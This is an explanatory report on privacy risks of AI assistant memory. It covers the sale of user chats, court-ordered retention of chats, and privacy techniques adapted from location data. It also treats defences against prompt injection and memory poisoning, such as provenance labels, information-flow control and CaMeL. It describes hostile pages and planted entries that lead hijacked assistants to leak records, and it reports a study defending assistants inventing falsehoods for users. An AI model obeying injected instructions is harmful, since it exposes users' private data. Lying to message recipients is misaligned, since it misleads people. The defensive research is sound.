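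Users of an affected assistant could have done very little to protect themselves. They might never have heard of MemTensor, and avoiding suspicious web pages and emails would not have helped.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, often for weeks or months. It keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform and the chats on 1 December.

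Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to intervene. According to a press release from California's attorney general, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), there were more than 21 million US accounts. Minors had registered more than 2.1 million of these.

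The data links each chat to the user's profile and includes IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or physicians.

The attorneys general objected that Character.AI's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. They also had reason to ask who would get the data, because the only bidder named so far had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

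Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale would only partly address the objection. If California's figures are right, the chats of about 19 million other US accounts would still be for sale, and some of those accounts may belong to children who gave a false age when they signed up.

Transferring Character.AI's old chats to a new owner would not necessarily be a misuse of the data, since users would need them to continue their conversations. But Monteiro and colleagues found that people care a great deal about who receives such data, and these users' chats may end up with a different company from the one they chose to confide in.

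### A court order to keep deleted chats

Courts can also require a company to keep or hand over conversations. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, ordered the company to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted to search that output for copies of their articles.

The order applied to users who had nothing to do with the dispute. It covered chats, including deleted ones, on the free and paid consumer plans, but not on the Enterprise and education versions. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under the order ended on 26 September 2025.

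In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' side 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld this in January 2026. Removing names may not hide who wrote a chat, as Wen and Li's experiments with interviews showed. The main protection for users is a court order that restricts who may see the chats and what they may do with them, but the order does not bind someone who steals the chats.

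### What each route exposes

| Route | What the recipient gets | Would the user notice? | Would deleting records earlier have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw theft | The memory files, plus keys to the assistant | Probably not | Yes, if the user had removed them from every file |
| Stolen Claude sessions | Potentially everything the user can open, until the session ends | Only through odd usage or a warning | Yes, for both chats and memory entries |
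| MemTensor compromise | Credentials, and possibly the text of new requests | Probably not | No |
| Character.AI sale | Chat histories, linked to users' profiles | Yes, from news of the sale | Only if the company had erased its own copy |
| Order to produce ChatGPT logs | A sample of 20 million chats without names | From the news, but not whether their own chats were included | Only if OpenAI had erased the chat before the order to keep it |

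Deletion works best against thieves, because they get only what is still on the device or visible in the account. Someone who breaks into a user's account can't see the log that OpenAI keeps for 30 days after the user deletes a memory. But the user has to delete every copy, including any memory entries that Claude made from a deleted chat.

Deleting a chat protects a user against a buyer or a court only if the company erases its own copy, which the user cannot inspect. People had some time to act before the Character.AI sale, because the attorneys general announced their objection a week before the auction. Someone who deleted a chat that week would have had to trust the company to remove it from its servers before any data changed hands. ChatGPT users had no such chance in 2025, because the order applied to chats they deleted after it took effect.

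## Privacy methods from location data applied to assistant memory

Deleting a record also prevents the assistant from using it. Researchers who share location data have the same problem and have developed several methods that trade some accuracy for privacy. Not all of these methods work for an assistant's memory, because they suit tasks like traffic planning that use data about crowds, while an assistant needs data about one person.

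### Vaguer records and larger groups

The simplest method is coarsening, or making records vaguer. In the phone studies, coarsening alone did little to stop a few points from singling people out. A stricter version, k-anonymity, requires each person's record to look the same as those of at least k − 1 others. With k = 10, the data holder widens areas and time windows, or leaves values out, until every record matches at least nine others.

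An app can also use k-anonymity for a single request. Someone in Paris looking for a nearby restaurant could send an area that contains k plausible locations, or the real location along with k − 1 false ones. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) points out that false locations help only if they look as likely as the real one. An adversary can rule out a point in the middle of the Seine, and one who knows the user's habits can rule out many others.

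Even if an adversary cannot tell which record in a group of ten belongs to which person, they still learn anything that all ten have in common, such as visits to a cancer clinic.

A single memory is easy to coarsen: "works night shifts at St Mary's" could become "works shifts in healthcare". Making a whole memory store k-anonymous is much harder because it covers so many subjects. Suppose a company has a million users and reduces each store to 20 independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the users. There are 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) possible combinations, or roughly one per user. The company would have to drop four facts to average more than ten users per combination, and even then some combinations could have fewer than the ten users that k-anonymity requires when k = 10.

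A real store with 200 entries in ordinary language would lose nearly everything. What remained might also be too vague to use safely, since an assistant with only "a food allergy" in memory cannot identify which recipes to avoid.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a data holder releases. The holder usually meets it by adding random noise. For any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data,

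Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S],

where K is the program that adds the noise, S is any set of possible results, and ε sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε means more privacy. Unlike k-anonymity, the limit holds whatever the adversary already knows.

Suppose an AI company wants to publish how many of its users have asked about insomnia. One person can change the count by at most 1, and with ε = 0.1 the standard method adds or subtracts about 10 on average. That error is negligible if the true count is 50,000. But if the database is one user's memory, the true count is 0 or 1, and noise of that size hides the answer.

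Andrés and colleagues met this problem with location apps. If the only person in the data is the user, differential privacy requires the app to send almost the same thing from Paris as from London, so the provider cannot suggest a restaurant. Their alternative, geo-indistinguishability, makes nearby places hard to tell apart and distant ones easy:

Pr[K(x) ∈ Z] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × Pr[K(x′) ∈ Z],

where x and x′ are any two locations, d is the distance between them, K(x) is the random point that the phone reports instead of x, and Z is any set of possible points.

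In the paper's example, a user in a Paris café wants the probability of reporting any given point to differ by at most a factor of 4 between locations 200 metres apart, so ε is ln 4 / 0.2, or about 6.9 per kilometre. If the provider thought two such locations were equally likely, the reported point can make it at most 80% sure of one of them. For two places a kilometre apart, the limit rises to 4⁵, or 1,024, so the provider can still identify the right part of the city.

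The reported point falls within 690 metres of the café 95% of the time. To find restaurants within 300 metres of the café, the phone therefore requests all restaurants within 990 metres of the reported point and discards those too far from the café. In Paris, this adds only about 318 kilobytes per search.

However, the protection weakens with repeated use, because the values of ε add up if the phone draws fresh noise for every search. Ten searches from the same café raise the factor at 200 metres from 4 to 4¹⁰, or about a million. If an assistant looked up restaurants near its user's home every week, the user would lose most of the protection within a few months. Andrés and colleagues expected that better methods could protect many locations at once, but left this for later work.

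An assistant could use this kind of noise when it sends a location to a tool, and something similar for ages, incomes or dates. A restaurant suggestion is still useful if the restaurant is 500 metres further away, but most memories have no equivalent of distance. Replacing a drug with one that has a similar name could be dangerous. If an assistant has to say whether its user is allergic to penicillin, and must be equally accurate for people with and without the allergy, ordinary differential privacy with ε = 1 limits its accuracy to e/(1 + e), or about 73%.

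Researchers are still trying to adapt noise to assistant memory. *DP-MIND* (2026) proposes adding noise to each section of a long text before a remote model processes it, and trains the system to answer correctly despite the noise. But *MemPrivacy* (2026) argues that formal privacy methods still fit poorly with ordinary use, in which people tell a cloud-hosted model sensitive facts and expect it to use them later.

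### Giving answers instead of data

A phone company can also keep its records private and answer questions about them, such as how many phones travelled between two districts on Monday. Outsiders never receive a location trace, but they can still learn about one person by combining answers. Suppose 41 phones were at a hospital overnight, and the count falls to 40 when residents of one street are excluded. An adversary who knows that a nurse lives on that street has probably learned that the nurse worked that night. The company can make this harder by refusing questions about small groups, adding noise to its answers or limiting the number of questions.

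An assistant's retrieval is similar in that an outside app asking for dinner ideas never opens the memory store, and only a few relevant records influence the reply. However, the model receives the records themselves, and assistants do not normally track how much their answers have disclosed. In the laboratory tests of a shared health agent, 30 requests extracted a quarter of the store.

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant's replies can together reveal a fact that none of them states. For example, a meal-planning app that never asks whether the user has diabetes can still infer the diagnosis if it keeps receiving suggestions that take blood sugar into account.

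In their design, the model that writes the replies never sees the records. Separate, trusted software reads them and chooses from a fixed public list of "views", which are general instructions such as to give advice suited to a strict budget. It chooses partly at random:

Pr[v] ∝ exp(ε·u(v) / 2Δ),

where u(v) is how well view v suits the user's records, and Δ is the most that this score can change when the records about one sensitive subject change. Each choice uses up part of a fixed privacy budget for every sensitive subject that the records touch. Once a budget runs out, the app gets generic advice.

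The test used 320 pairs of invented memory stores. The stores in each pair differed only in four to six entries that pointed to a sensitive attribute, such as an illness or debt. A program estimated from 16 replies how likely they were to have come from the store with the attribute. The ranges below cover three small models.

| What the model received | How often the program ranked the right store higher | Personalisation score, out of 100 |
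|---|---|---|
| A generic instruction | 50% | 38–43 |
| The relevant records | 84–94% | 49–53 |
| Only the records suited to the task | 83–96% | 47–53 |
| The relevant records, with a filter on the replies | 79–89% | 48–52 |
| The relevant records with sensitive details masked | 50% | 30–39 |
| A randomly chosen view, within the budget | 49–54% | 51 |

Guessing would score 50%. Filtering the replies helped little, probably because the clue lies in what the assistant recommends and not in a word that a filter could remove. The views kept nearly all of the personalisation and lowered the program's score to about 50%.

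The budget is a problem for an assistant that someone uses for years. In this test, it allowed three personalised choices per sensitive subject. A daily user of the meal planner could exhaust that in a week, and a developer who renewed the budget would weaken the guarantee. The guarantee is also looser than the results suggest, because it would still hold if an adversary's certainty about an attribute rose from 50% to 88%. It covers only the records that the developers have linked to that attribute, so a passing remark about test strips might not be protected.

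Views also cannot convey specific facts. They could work well for an outside app, but the user would still need the assistant to look up details such as which antibiotic caused a rash last year.

### Keeping less

A phone company that deletes its logs after a month has less data that could leak than one that keeps them for years. An assistant can similarly keep less by storing a summary instead of the full conversation. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The researchers hid random codes in 500 chat histories and tried to get the agent to reveal them. They also asked it ordinary questions that it could answer only from memory.

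| What the agent stored | Codes extracted, Gemma 3 12B | Codes extracted, GPT-4o-mini | Questions answered, Gemma 3 12B | Questions answered, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full messages | 73% | 70% | 57% | 59% |
| Key personal facts | 29% | 28% | 52% | 54% |
| One sentence per session | 27% | 2% | 50% | 52% |

Storing only key facts cut extraction by about 60% and lowered the share of correct answers by about five percentage points. When full messages were stored, retrieving six records at a time instead of one raised extraction on Gemma from 47% to about 90%. When only key facts were stored, the number of records retrieved made no difference, because a code left out of the summary could not be retrieved.

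The 60% figure probably overstates how well summaries protect personal information, because a summary would leave out a meaningless code but keep a key personal fact such as a diagnosis. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, a model that read only session summaries could still infer about half of each person's attributes.

Developers can also remove entries that seem unimportant. *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) scored each of 27,021 stored items by how recently and how often the agent had used it, how many other items it was linked to, and its age. Removing the lowest-scoring 9.8% reduced correct answers only from 30.0% to 28.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers wanted to save space and did not test privacy. The scores do not measure how sensitive an item is, so a diagnosis that the agent often used would stay.

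### Deleting a fact and its traces

Chen and colleagues also used 50 chat histories to test whether a deleted code survives in the agent's summaries. When the agent stored only full messages, deleting the text that contained a code made the code unrecoverable. When it also stored summaries of key facts, an attacker could still recover about 20% of the codes after the deletion, no fewer than before. Rewriting the summary without the code, deleting the summary, or blacking out the code each reduced recovery to zero.

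The assistant's own replies can also preserve a fact that the user has deleted. Suppose the nurse in the earlier examples deletes the message about night shifts. The chat still contains the assistant's suggestion to book a dentist appointment for late afternoon, after the nurse has slept, and later replies may use it.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that three commercial assistants could still reveal information after users tried to delete it. When a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it brought the fact up in its next reply. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it would not retain it, but mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, deleting the messages that mentioned Paris left other replies that revealed the city. These are single examples, so they do not show how often deletion fails.

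Ohrimenko's solution, DeLLM, records which earlier messages the model had in its input when it wrote each reply. To delete message m, it removes the whole set

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′₁) ∪ Dep(m′₂) ∪ …,

where m′₁, m′₂ and so on are the replies that the model wrote with m in its input. The set also includes any replies based on those replies. If every reply drew on the whole conversation, deleting one early message would erase almost everything after it. DeLLM therefore gives the model at most five relevant messages at a time.

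In one test, 100 invented users each told the assistant ten facts and then asked it to forget one. The table shows how often the assistant could still answer a question about that fact.

| System | GPT-4.1-nano, before | GPT-4.1-nano, after | GPT-5-nano, before | GPT-5-nano, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98.5% |
| DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |
| No memory, so the model had to guess | 1% | 1% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

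DeLLM still answered all the questions about facts that users had not asked it to forget. In a second test, with longer facts about invented authors, the score of GPT-5-nano with ordinary memory rose from 89% to 95% after users asked it to forget facts. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because the request to forget a fact repeated it just before the question.

Searching for similar messages and deleting them worked less well than DeLLM. To remove as much, the search had to be so broad that correct answers about other facts fell to 26%. In a test on ordinary conversations, though, DeLLM's short input led it to answer 5 to 7 percentage points fewer questions than a model that could read everything.

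DeLLM does not track links between a user's own messages, so deleting "I live in Paris" may leave behind a separate remark about running along the Seine. Ohrimenko's definition also allows the software to mark a message as unavailable to the model without erasing it. This would help against a hijacked assistant, but a thief who copied the database or a court that ordered the company to hand it over could still get the message.

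### Rewriting text before it is sent or stored

A user can also keep a fact out of the store by wording a question differently. Dash and colleagues built a tool, Attribution Shield, that suggests less personal wording. For example, it would change a statement that the user needs to quit cannabis into a general question about ways to quit. They tested two versions of the tool on about 36 real messages that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. Human reviewers found 96% to 100% of the rewritten messages more private, and judged that 87% to 91% still got a useful answer.

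This is an easy way to avoid an unwanted memory, but a "more private" question can still reveal something. Someone who asks ten general questions about quitting cannabis has shown an interest in the subject. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) makes the same objection to all such rewriting, which gives an attacker less information but does not prevent inference. Writing style can also help identify a user. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) proposes a tool that finds the features that identified an author, such as sentence length or favourite words, and rewrites the text to change them. In Pham and colleagues' tests, though, disguising both style and personal details did little to stop an attacker from linking a user's chats.

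Assistants also write to other people on a user's behalf. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, compared three ways to protect a private detail in such messages: leaving it out, making it vaguer or replacing it with a plausible falsehood. They tested seven models on 792 scenarios, such as asking a manager for time off without mentioning a job interview. A simulated recipient asked two follow-up questions, and another model then tried to guess the detail. The leakage score counts an exact guess as 1 and a guess in the right category as 0.5.

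| What the assistant did | Leakage | Usefulness | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | 95% | 6.2 points |
| Left the detail out | 16% | 82% | 8.3 points |
| Made it vaguer | 24% | 81% | 11.8 points |
| Replaced it with a falsehood | 22% | 94% | 3.9 points |

Vague answers, the equivalent of coarsening a location, did worst overall. They sounded evasive and prompted questions that drew out the truth. Xiao and colleagues prefer false answers because these barely reduce usefulness, but leaving the detail out leaked less.

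Falsehoods also mislead the recipient. Xiao and colleagues defend falsehoods as a way for users to control what others learn about them, but rule them out where someone needs the truth, as a doctor does. They say the assistant should invent details only about the user, yet in their own example, a user tells a partner that a different colleague was disciplined at work, which is a lie about two other people.

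A false detail would be even worse in memory, because the assistant would later rely on it. *MemPrivacy* instead replaces each sensitive detail with a placeholder that gives only its type, such as "medical condition", before the message reaches the cloud service. The user's own device then puts the real value back. This works well for a name or account number that the assistant only has to copy, but less well for a detail that should shape the advice. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a version of this method hid the attribute completely, but the replies were less personal than those written without any memory.

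### Which methods carry over

| Method | Adversary it addresses | Does it carry over to assistant memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Someone matching nameless records to people, or a tool provider | Partly: it works for facts that remain useful when vague |
| k-anonymity | Someone who obtains a dataset without names | Not at all for a whole store, which contains too many facts |
| Differential privacy | Someone studying published statistics | Fully for statistics about many users; not at all for recalling one user's facts |
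| Geo-indistinguishability | A tool provider that receives the user's location | Partly: it suits locations and some numbers, but wears off with repeated use |
| Limited questions with a privacy budget | An outside app that sees only the assistant's replies | Partly: the budget runs out, and the app cannot get specific facts |
| Storing summaries | Someone who copies the store or questions the assistant | Partly: summaries keep the most important facts |
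| Deleting a record and everything derived from it | A thief, a buyer, a court or a hijacked assistant | Fully, if the company erases every copy before the adversary gets access |
| Rewriting text | The AI company, or the recipient of a message | Partly: subject matter and style still give clues |

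## Limiting what a hijacked assistant can read, write and send

An attacker who hijacks an assistant can still take whatever records remain after deletion and summarising. Developers try to make hijacking rarer by training models to ignore instructions in web pages and emails. They can also limit what a hijacked assistant can do, which matters more if the training sometimes fails.

### How often injected instructions still succeed

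Training teaches a model to prioritize its user's instructions over text that arrives through a tool. Some filters outside the model remove suspicious passages before the model reads them, and others mark external text so the model can tell it from the user's request.

Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages succeeded in 2.9% to 3.8% of OpenAI's tests, depending on which of three GPT-5.6 models was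 tested. The companies ran different tests, so the figures do not show whose models are safer. Both companies have released newer models since.

Even a low attack success rate matters if an assistant reads hostile text repeatedly, because the risk accumulates, as it does with planted memory entries. A 2.0% success rate over 15 independent attempts means about 0.13% per attempt. At that rate, an assistant that read one hostile page a week for five years would face 260 attempts and have about a 30% chance of at least one succeeding.

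Real attempts are not independent, though. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, operating a computer through the screen without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. Independent attempts would have reached that level after about eight. The 30% estimate may therefore be too high for an attacker who keeps reusing one method, but attackers will invent new methods over five years. They can also target many people at once. At 0.13% per attempt, one attack on each of a million assistants would succeed about 1,300 times on average.

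Published rates also depend on how hard the testers tried. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attacks got past a combination of two training methods every time, and past 12 other defences about as easily. Some developers therefore design the software surrounding the model on the assumption that an injected instruction will eventually succeed.

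### Giving the assistant less to read

Memory isolation keeps other people out of a user's store, but the user's own assistant can still read all of it. An assistant can also separate memory by purpose, as Claude Code does by project. If the nurse in the earlier examples kept cooking, health and job application records separate, an assistant hijacked by a hostile recipe page could read only the cooking records.

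Developers could instead give the model all stored memories and train it to use only the relevant ones. Pulipaka and colleagues found in PersistBench that failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3, with a median of 53%. A test counted as a failure if any one of three replies used an irrelevant memory. Memories about education intruded most often in answers to health questions, at a rate of 61%.

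Pulipaka and colleagues also tried selecting memories before the model saw them. At its strictest setting, a filter based on similarity of meaning cut intrusions from 50% to zero, but the model then failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of the tests that called for them, up from 20%. When another model chose the memories, intrusions fell only to 31%, and failures to make full use of helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

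One reason for this trade-off is that the intruding memories often had some connection to the question. When the researchers paired each question with the memories from a different test, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level. Unrelated records are easy to leave out, but it is much harder to decide whether a note about night shifts belongs with work or health. Someone who asks about poor sleep would want the assistant to have that note.

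PersistBench involved no attackers or tools, so its failure rates do not measure how often attackers would succeed in stealing data. A model that never mentions an irrelevant diagnosis might still disclose it in response to an instruction on a hostile page. Keeping records separate gives firmer protection, because a hijacked assistant cannot send a record that the software will not retrieve. The software must enforce this separation, because if the model can switch from the cooking records to the health records by itself, an injected instruction can make it do so.

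Turning memory off for a conversation keeps all the old records away from a hijacked assistant. This suits tasks such as summarising an unfamiliar website, where past conversations add little. The setting must stop the assistant from reading old memories as well as from saving new ones, and it should disconnect email and other apps, which may contain the same facts. It does not protect anything the user types or uploads during the conversation.

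### Controlling what enters memory

The simplest protection against memory poisoning is to store nothing from untrusted content. But much of what people want an assistant to remember comes from such content, like an appointment in a clinic's email. Under this rule, the assistant could save the appointment only if the user repeated it.

A less drastic approach is to label the stored entry with its source and restrict what the assistant can do with it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this with six models acting as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. Outside documents contained false payment details and contacts, as well as instructions to copy material to a stranger. The table shows the share of these planted items that later caused a wrong action.

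| Model | No labels | Labels that the model can see | Labels that the software enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

With enforcement, the software asked the user before letting an untrusted entry affect a payment or a message. The simulated user approved one bad request in ten, which accounts for all of Llama's remaining failures. When the user approved half of them, Llama's figure rose to 15%. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better against labels that only the model checks. The attacker's wording does not affect enforcement, which relies on the user reading the request.

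Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. Each genuine fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the software treated it as the user's own statement. This would be a minor inconvenience for someone whose assistant relies on the same few facts for years, but a larger one for someone who deals with new contacts every day.

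When the software did not enforce the labels, the assistant involved the user more often. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70% to 75% of requests without involving the user, because the software merged the user's answers with untrusted entries on the same subject and marked the result as untrusted. The assistant then asked the same questions again. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate solved this.

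A label is useful only if it stays with the information. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads a hostile web page and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, the note looks like the agent's own harmless memory. Passing information through a trusted tool can also hide its origin. In a small demonstration in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a false statement from the web had no effect while it carried a low-trust label. When the statement came through a trusted tool without that label, the attack succeeded every time. Keeping the original label prevented this, but the system also rejected a true correction from the web.

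Approval can fail in a similar way if the assistant shows a summary and stores something else. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a design in which an untrusted entry becomes trusted only when the user accepts the exact text on the screen, which the software then copies into a new entry. The user might still approve a false statement, but an attacker cannot hide an extra instruction in text the user never saw.

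Labels also make it possible to clean up after an attack. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew all the hostile documents. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that a model had saved were still in memory, compared with none when labels were used. Motwani did not measure how many genuine memories this removed.

### Controlling what leaves

Restricting web addresses limits where an assistant can send data, but Paul got around Claude's restriction. Allowing only a short list of approved sites would be safer, but it would make the assistant much less useful for research, and data could still leave through the AI company's own systems.

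The assistant can also ask the user for approval before sending any data. This works if each request shows the actual data and the recipient, and if requests are rare enough for people to read them. Kolluri and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

Information-flow control reduces the number of requests by working out which transfers are safe. The software attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything the model produces from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. For text z made from x and y,

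readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and z is untrusted if either x or y is. In the rules that Kolluri and colleagues use, the assistant may send data d to a group of recipients R if

the model's input is trusted, or R ⊆ readers(d).

The second condition means every recipient must already have permission to read the data. For actions with other consequences, such as a payment, the input must be trusted.

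Suppose the nurse asks the assistant to compare a web page about a medicine with a health record in memory. The page is untrusted, and anyone may read it. The record is trusted, and only the nurse and the nurse's doctor may read it. Once the model has both in its input, everything it writes is untrusted and only those two people may read it. If the page contains hostile instructions, the assistant might try any of these calls:

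| Attempted call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send the record to an address on the page | Blocked | The input is untrusted, and the recipient may not read the record |
| Search the web for the medicine and the nurse's diagnosis | Blocked | The search company may not read the record |
| Send a comparison to the doctor | Allowed | The doctor may read the record |
| Cancel a hospital appointment | Blocked unless the nurse approves | Untrusted text may not start such an action |

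The software does not need to recognise the attack, because the rules treat a harmless page the same way. This is also their main drawback, since the nurse may have wanted the web search. The rules also would not have stopped the page from putting false information into the comparison that went to the doctor.

Before the assistant opened the page, its input was trusted, so the rules would have allowed a search that included the diagnosis. Under these rules, anything the assistant does in response to the user's own request counts as something the user wanted. They would therefore not stop an assistant from mistakenly sharing too much with a restaurant search.

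These rules would have stopped Paul's attack on Claude. When Claude followed the hostile site's links, its input already contained a stranger's text and private memories that the site's owner had no permission to read. But if an assistant adds memories to every conversation, the same rules would stop it from following links on any untrusted page. Purpose-separated memory would help, because a conversation without private records has fewer restrictions.

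### Planning before reading

Another solution is to keep the page away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Its answers go into the program as stored values that the first model never sees.

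For the nurse, the program would fetch the page and the record, have the second model compare them, and show the result. It contains no step that sends an email, and nothing on the page can add one. The page could still affect an existing step. If the nurse had asked the assistant to email the address on the page, an attacker could choose that address. CaMeL therefore also checks where each value came from and who may receive it.

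*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. FIDES lets its planning model read untrusted text when a task requires it, but then blocks the model from taking certain actions. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents do office, banking, messaging and travel tasks.

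Researchers evaluated several successors in 2026:

- Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail when one agent gives work to another, because untrusted text from the first agent can reach the second as an instruction. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately.
- Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, extended the approach to memory. Their system keeps the security labels on stored results and shows the planner only a description of each one.
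- *APPA* (2026) suggests a permitted alternative when it blocks an action, so that the agent can continue.
- Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES. It tells the planning model what the rules are, so that the model can avoid breaking them.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CaMeL | From 12.9% to 0.0% | About 25 percentage points fewer |
| SPA, tasks over several requests | 0.2% with the checks | From 62.5% to 35.3% |
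| APPA | From 30–40% to 0% | From 90–93% to 64–77% |
| Prudentia, web browsing | From 15–61% to 0% | From 25–73% to 50–85% |

The systems faced different tests, so the rows can't be used to rank them. They consistently did well against attacks, but some of the attacks were weak. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-CaMeL test without any protection, and *APPA* left out AgentDojo because leading models now resist its standard attacks unaided. The main advantage of these systems is that their rules should also block untried attacks, provided the labels and rules are correct.

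How much usefulness the assistant loses depends mainly on its tasks. In Prudentia's browser test, the agent only had to comment on a post or vote for it, so it never needed to act on untrusted text. It completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent, which the injected instructions often confused. SPA did much worse because many of its tasks required the agent to act on outside information, such as paying an emailed invoice.

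SPA is the closest of these to an assistant with long-term memory, and most users would not accept losing nearly half of the completed tasks. Better models may reduce this loss. In multi-CaMeL's usefulness test, which was separate from its security test, the loss averaged about 14 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Labels can also become stricter the longer an agent works, as private data mix with other data, a problem researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks without a language model and counted the steps that received a "sensitive" label. Labels spread less when agents passed data directly to one another instead of through a coordinator, and when only certain agents could use sensitive tools, but no arrangement prevented the spread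 completely. A memory system used for years would need a safe way to remove labels, such as with the user's approval.

Approval can be more meaningful when safe actions don't require it. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed. Basic information-flow control reduced this to 32, and FIDES to 19, with similar completion rates. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of untrusted text once. If an email contains ten jobs for the assistant, the user can approve the email instead of each action. This is convenient, but a careless approval then has greater consequences.

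### Protecting the store itself

On-device processing, encryption and sealed servers protect memory from people who try to reach it without going through the assistant. On-device processing keeps the records and the model on the user's computer or phone. If only the records are there, the assistant still has to send some of them to a company's servers whenever it uses a cloud model.

Encryption protects stored records only from those who don't have the key. While a model in the cloud is using the records, sealed server hardware protects them by having the processor encrypt the program's working memory, so that the server's operator cannot read it. Before sending any data, the user's device can check a signed statement from the processor about which program is running.

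| Protection | Who it stops | Who it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Records and model on the user's device | The AI company, a buyer of the company, or a court that orders it to hand over records | Malicious software on the device |
| Encrypted storage, with the company holding the key | Someone who copies the database without the key | The company, a court, or anyone logged in as the user |
| Encrypted storage, with only the user holding the key | The company, a buyer or a court, while the records are encrypted | Malicious software on the user's device |
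| Sealed servers | The company's staff and intruders on its servers | Anyone logged in as the user, or someone who gets a malicious program approved |

None of these protections stops a hijacked assistant, because the assistant has permission to read the records. The device or server decrypts them for the model, and an injected instruction takes effect after decryption. On a sealed server, the approved program would carry out the hostile request just as it would a genuine one.

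Local storage does not prevent memory poisoning either. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that keeps all its data on the user's machine but still records which agent wrote each entry and gives each agent a trust score. In a test, an agent that had behaved well began to add contradictory entries, and its score fell by 72%. The score falls gradually, so some bad entries could enter memory before the system reacts.

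### The case for broader access

An assistant is most helpful when it can connect different parts of someone's life. It might notice that a new medicine makes night shifts harder, or that a planned holiday clashes with a hospital appointment. Strictly separating those parts would prevent this. Users get these benefits every day, while nobody has reported a victim of the 2026 flaws in Claude and ChatGPT. Too many warnings could also reduce security, because users would stop reading them.

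These are good reasons not to restrict everything, but they do not justify giving an assistant all its powers at once. Unlike a bad recommendation, which a user can delete, a leaked diagnosis cannot be taken back, and any victims of the 2026 flaws might never have noticed the leak. The useful connections in these examples need nothing beyond broad access to the user's own records, so the assistant could make them in a conversation where it neither opens strangers' web pages nor sends anything out.

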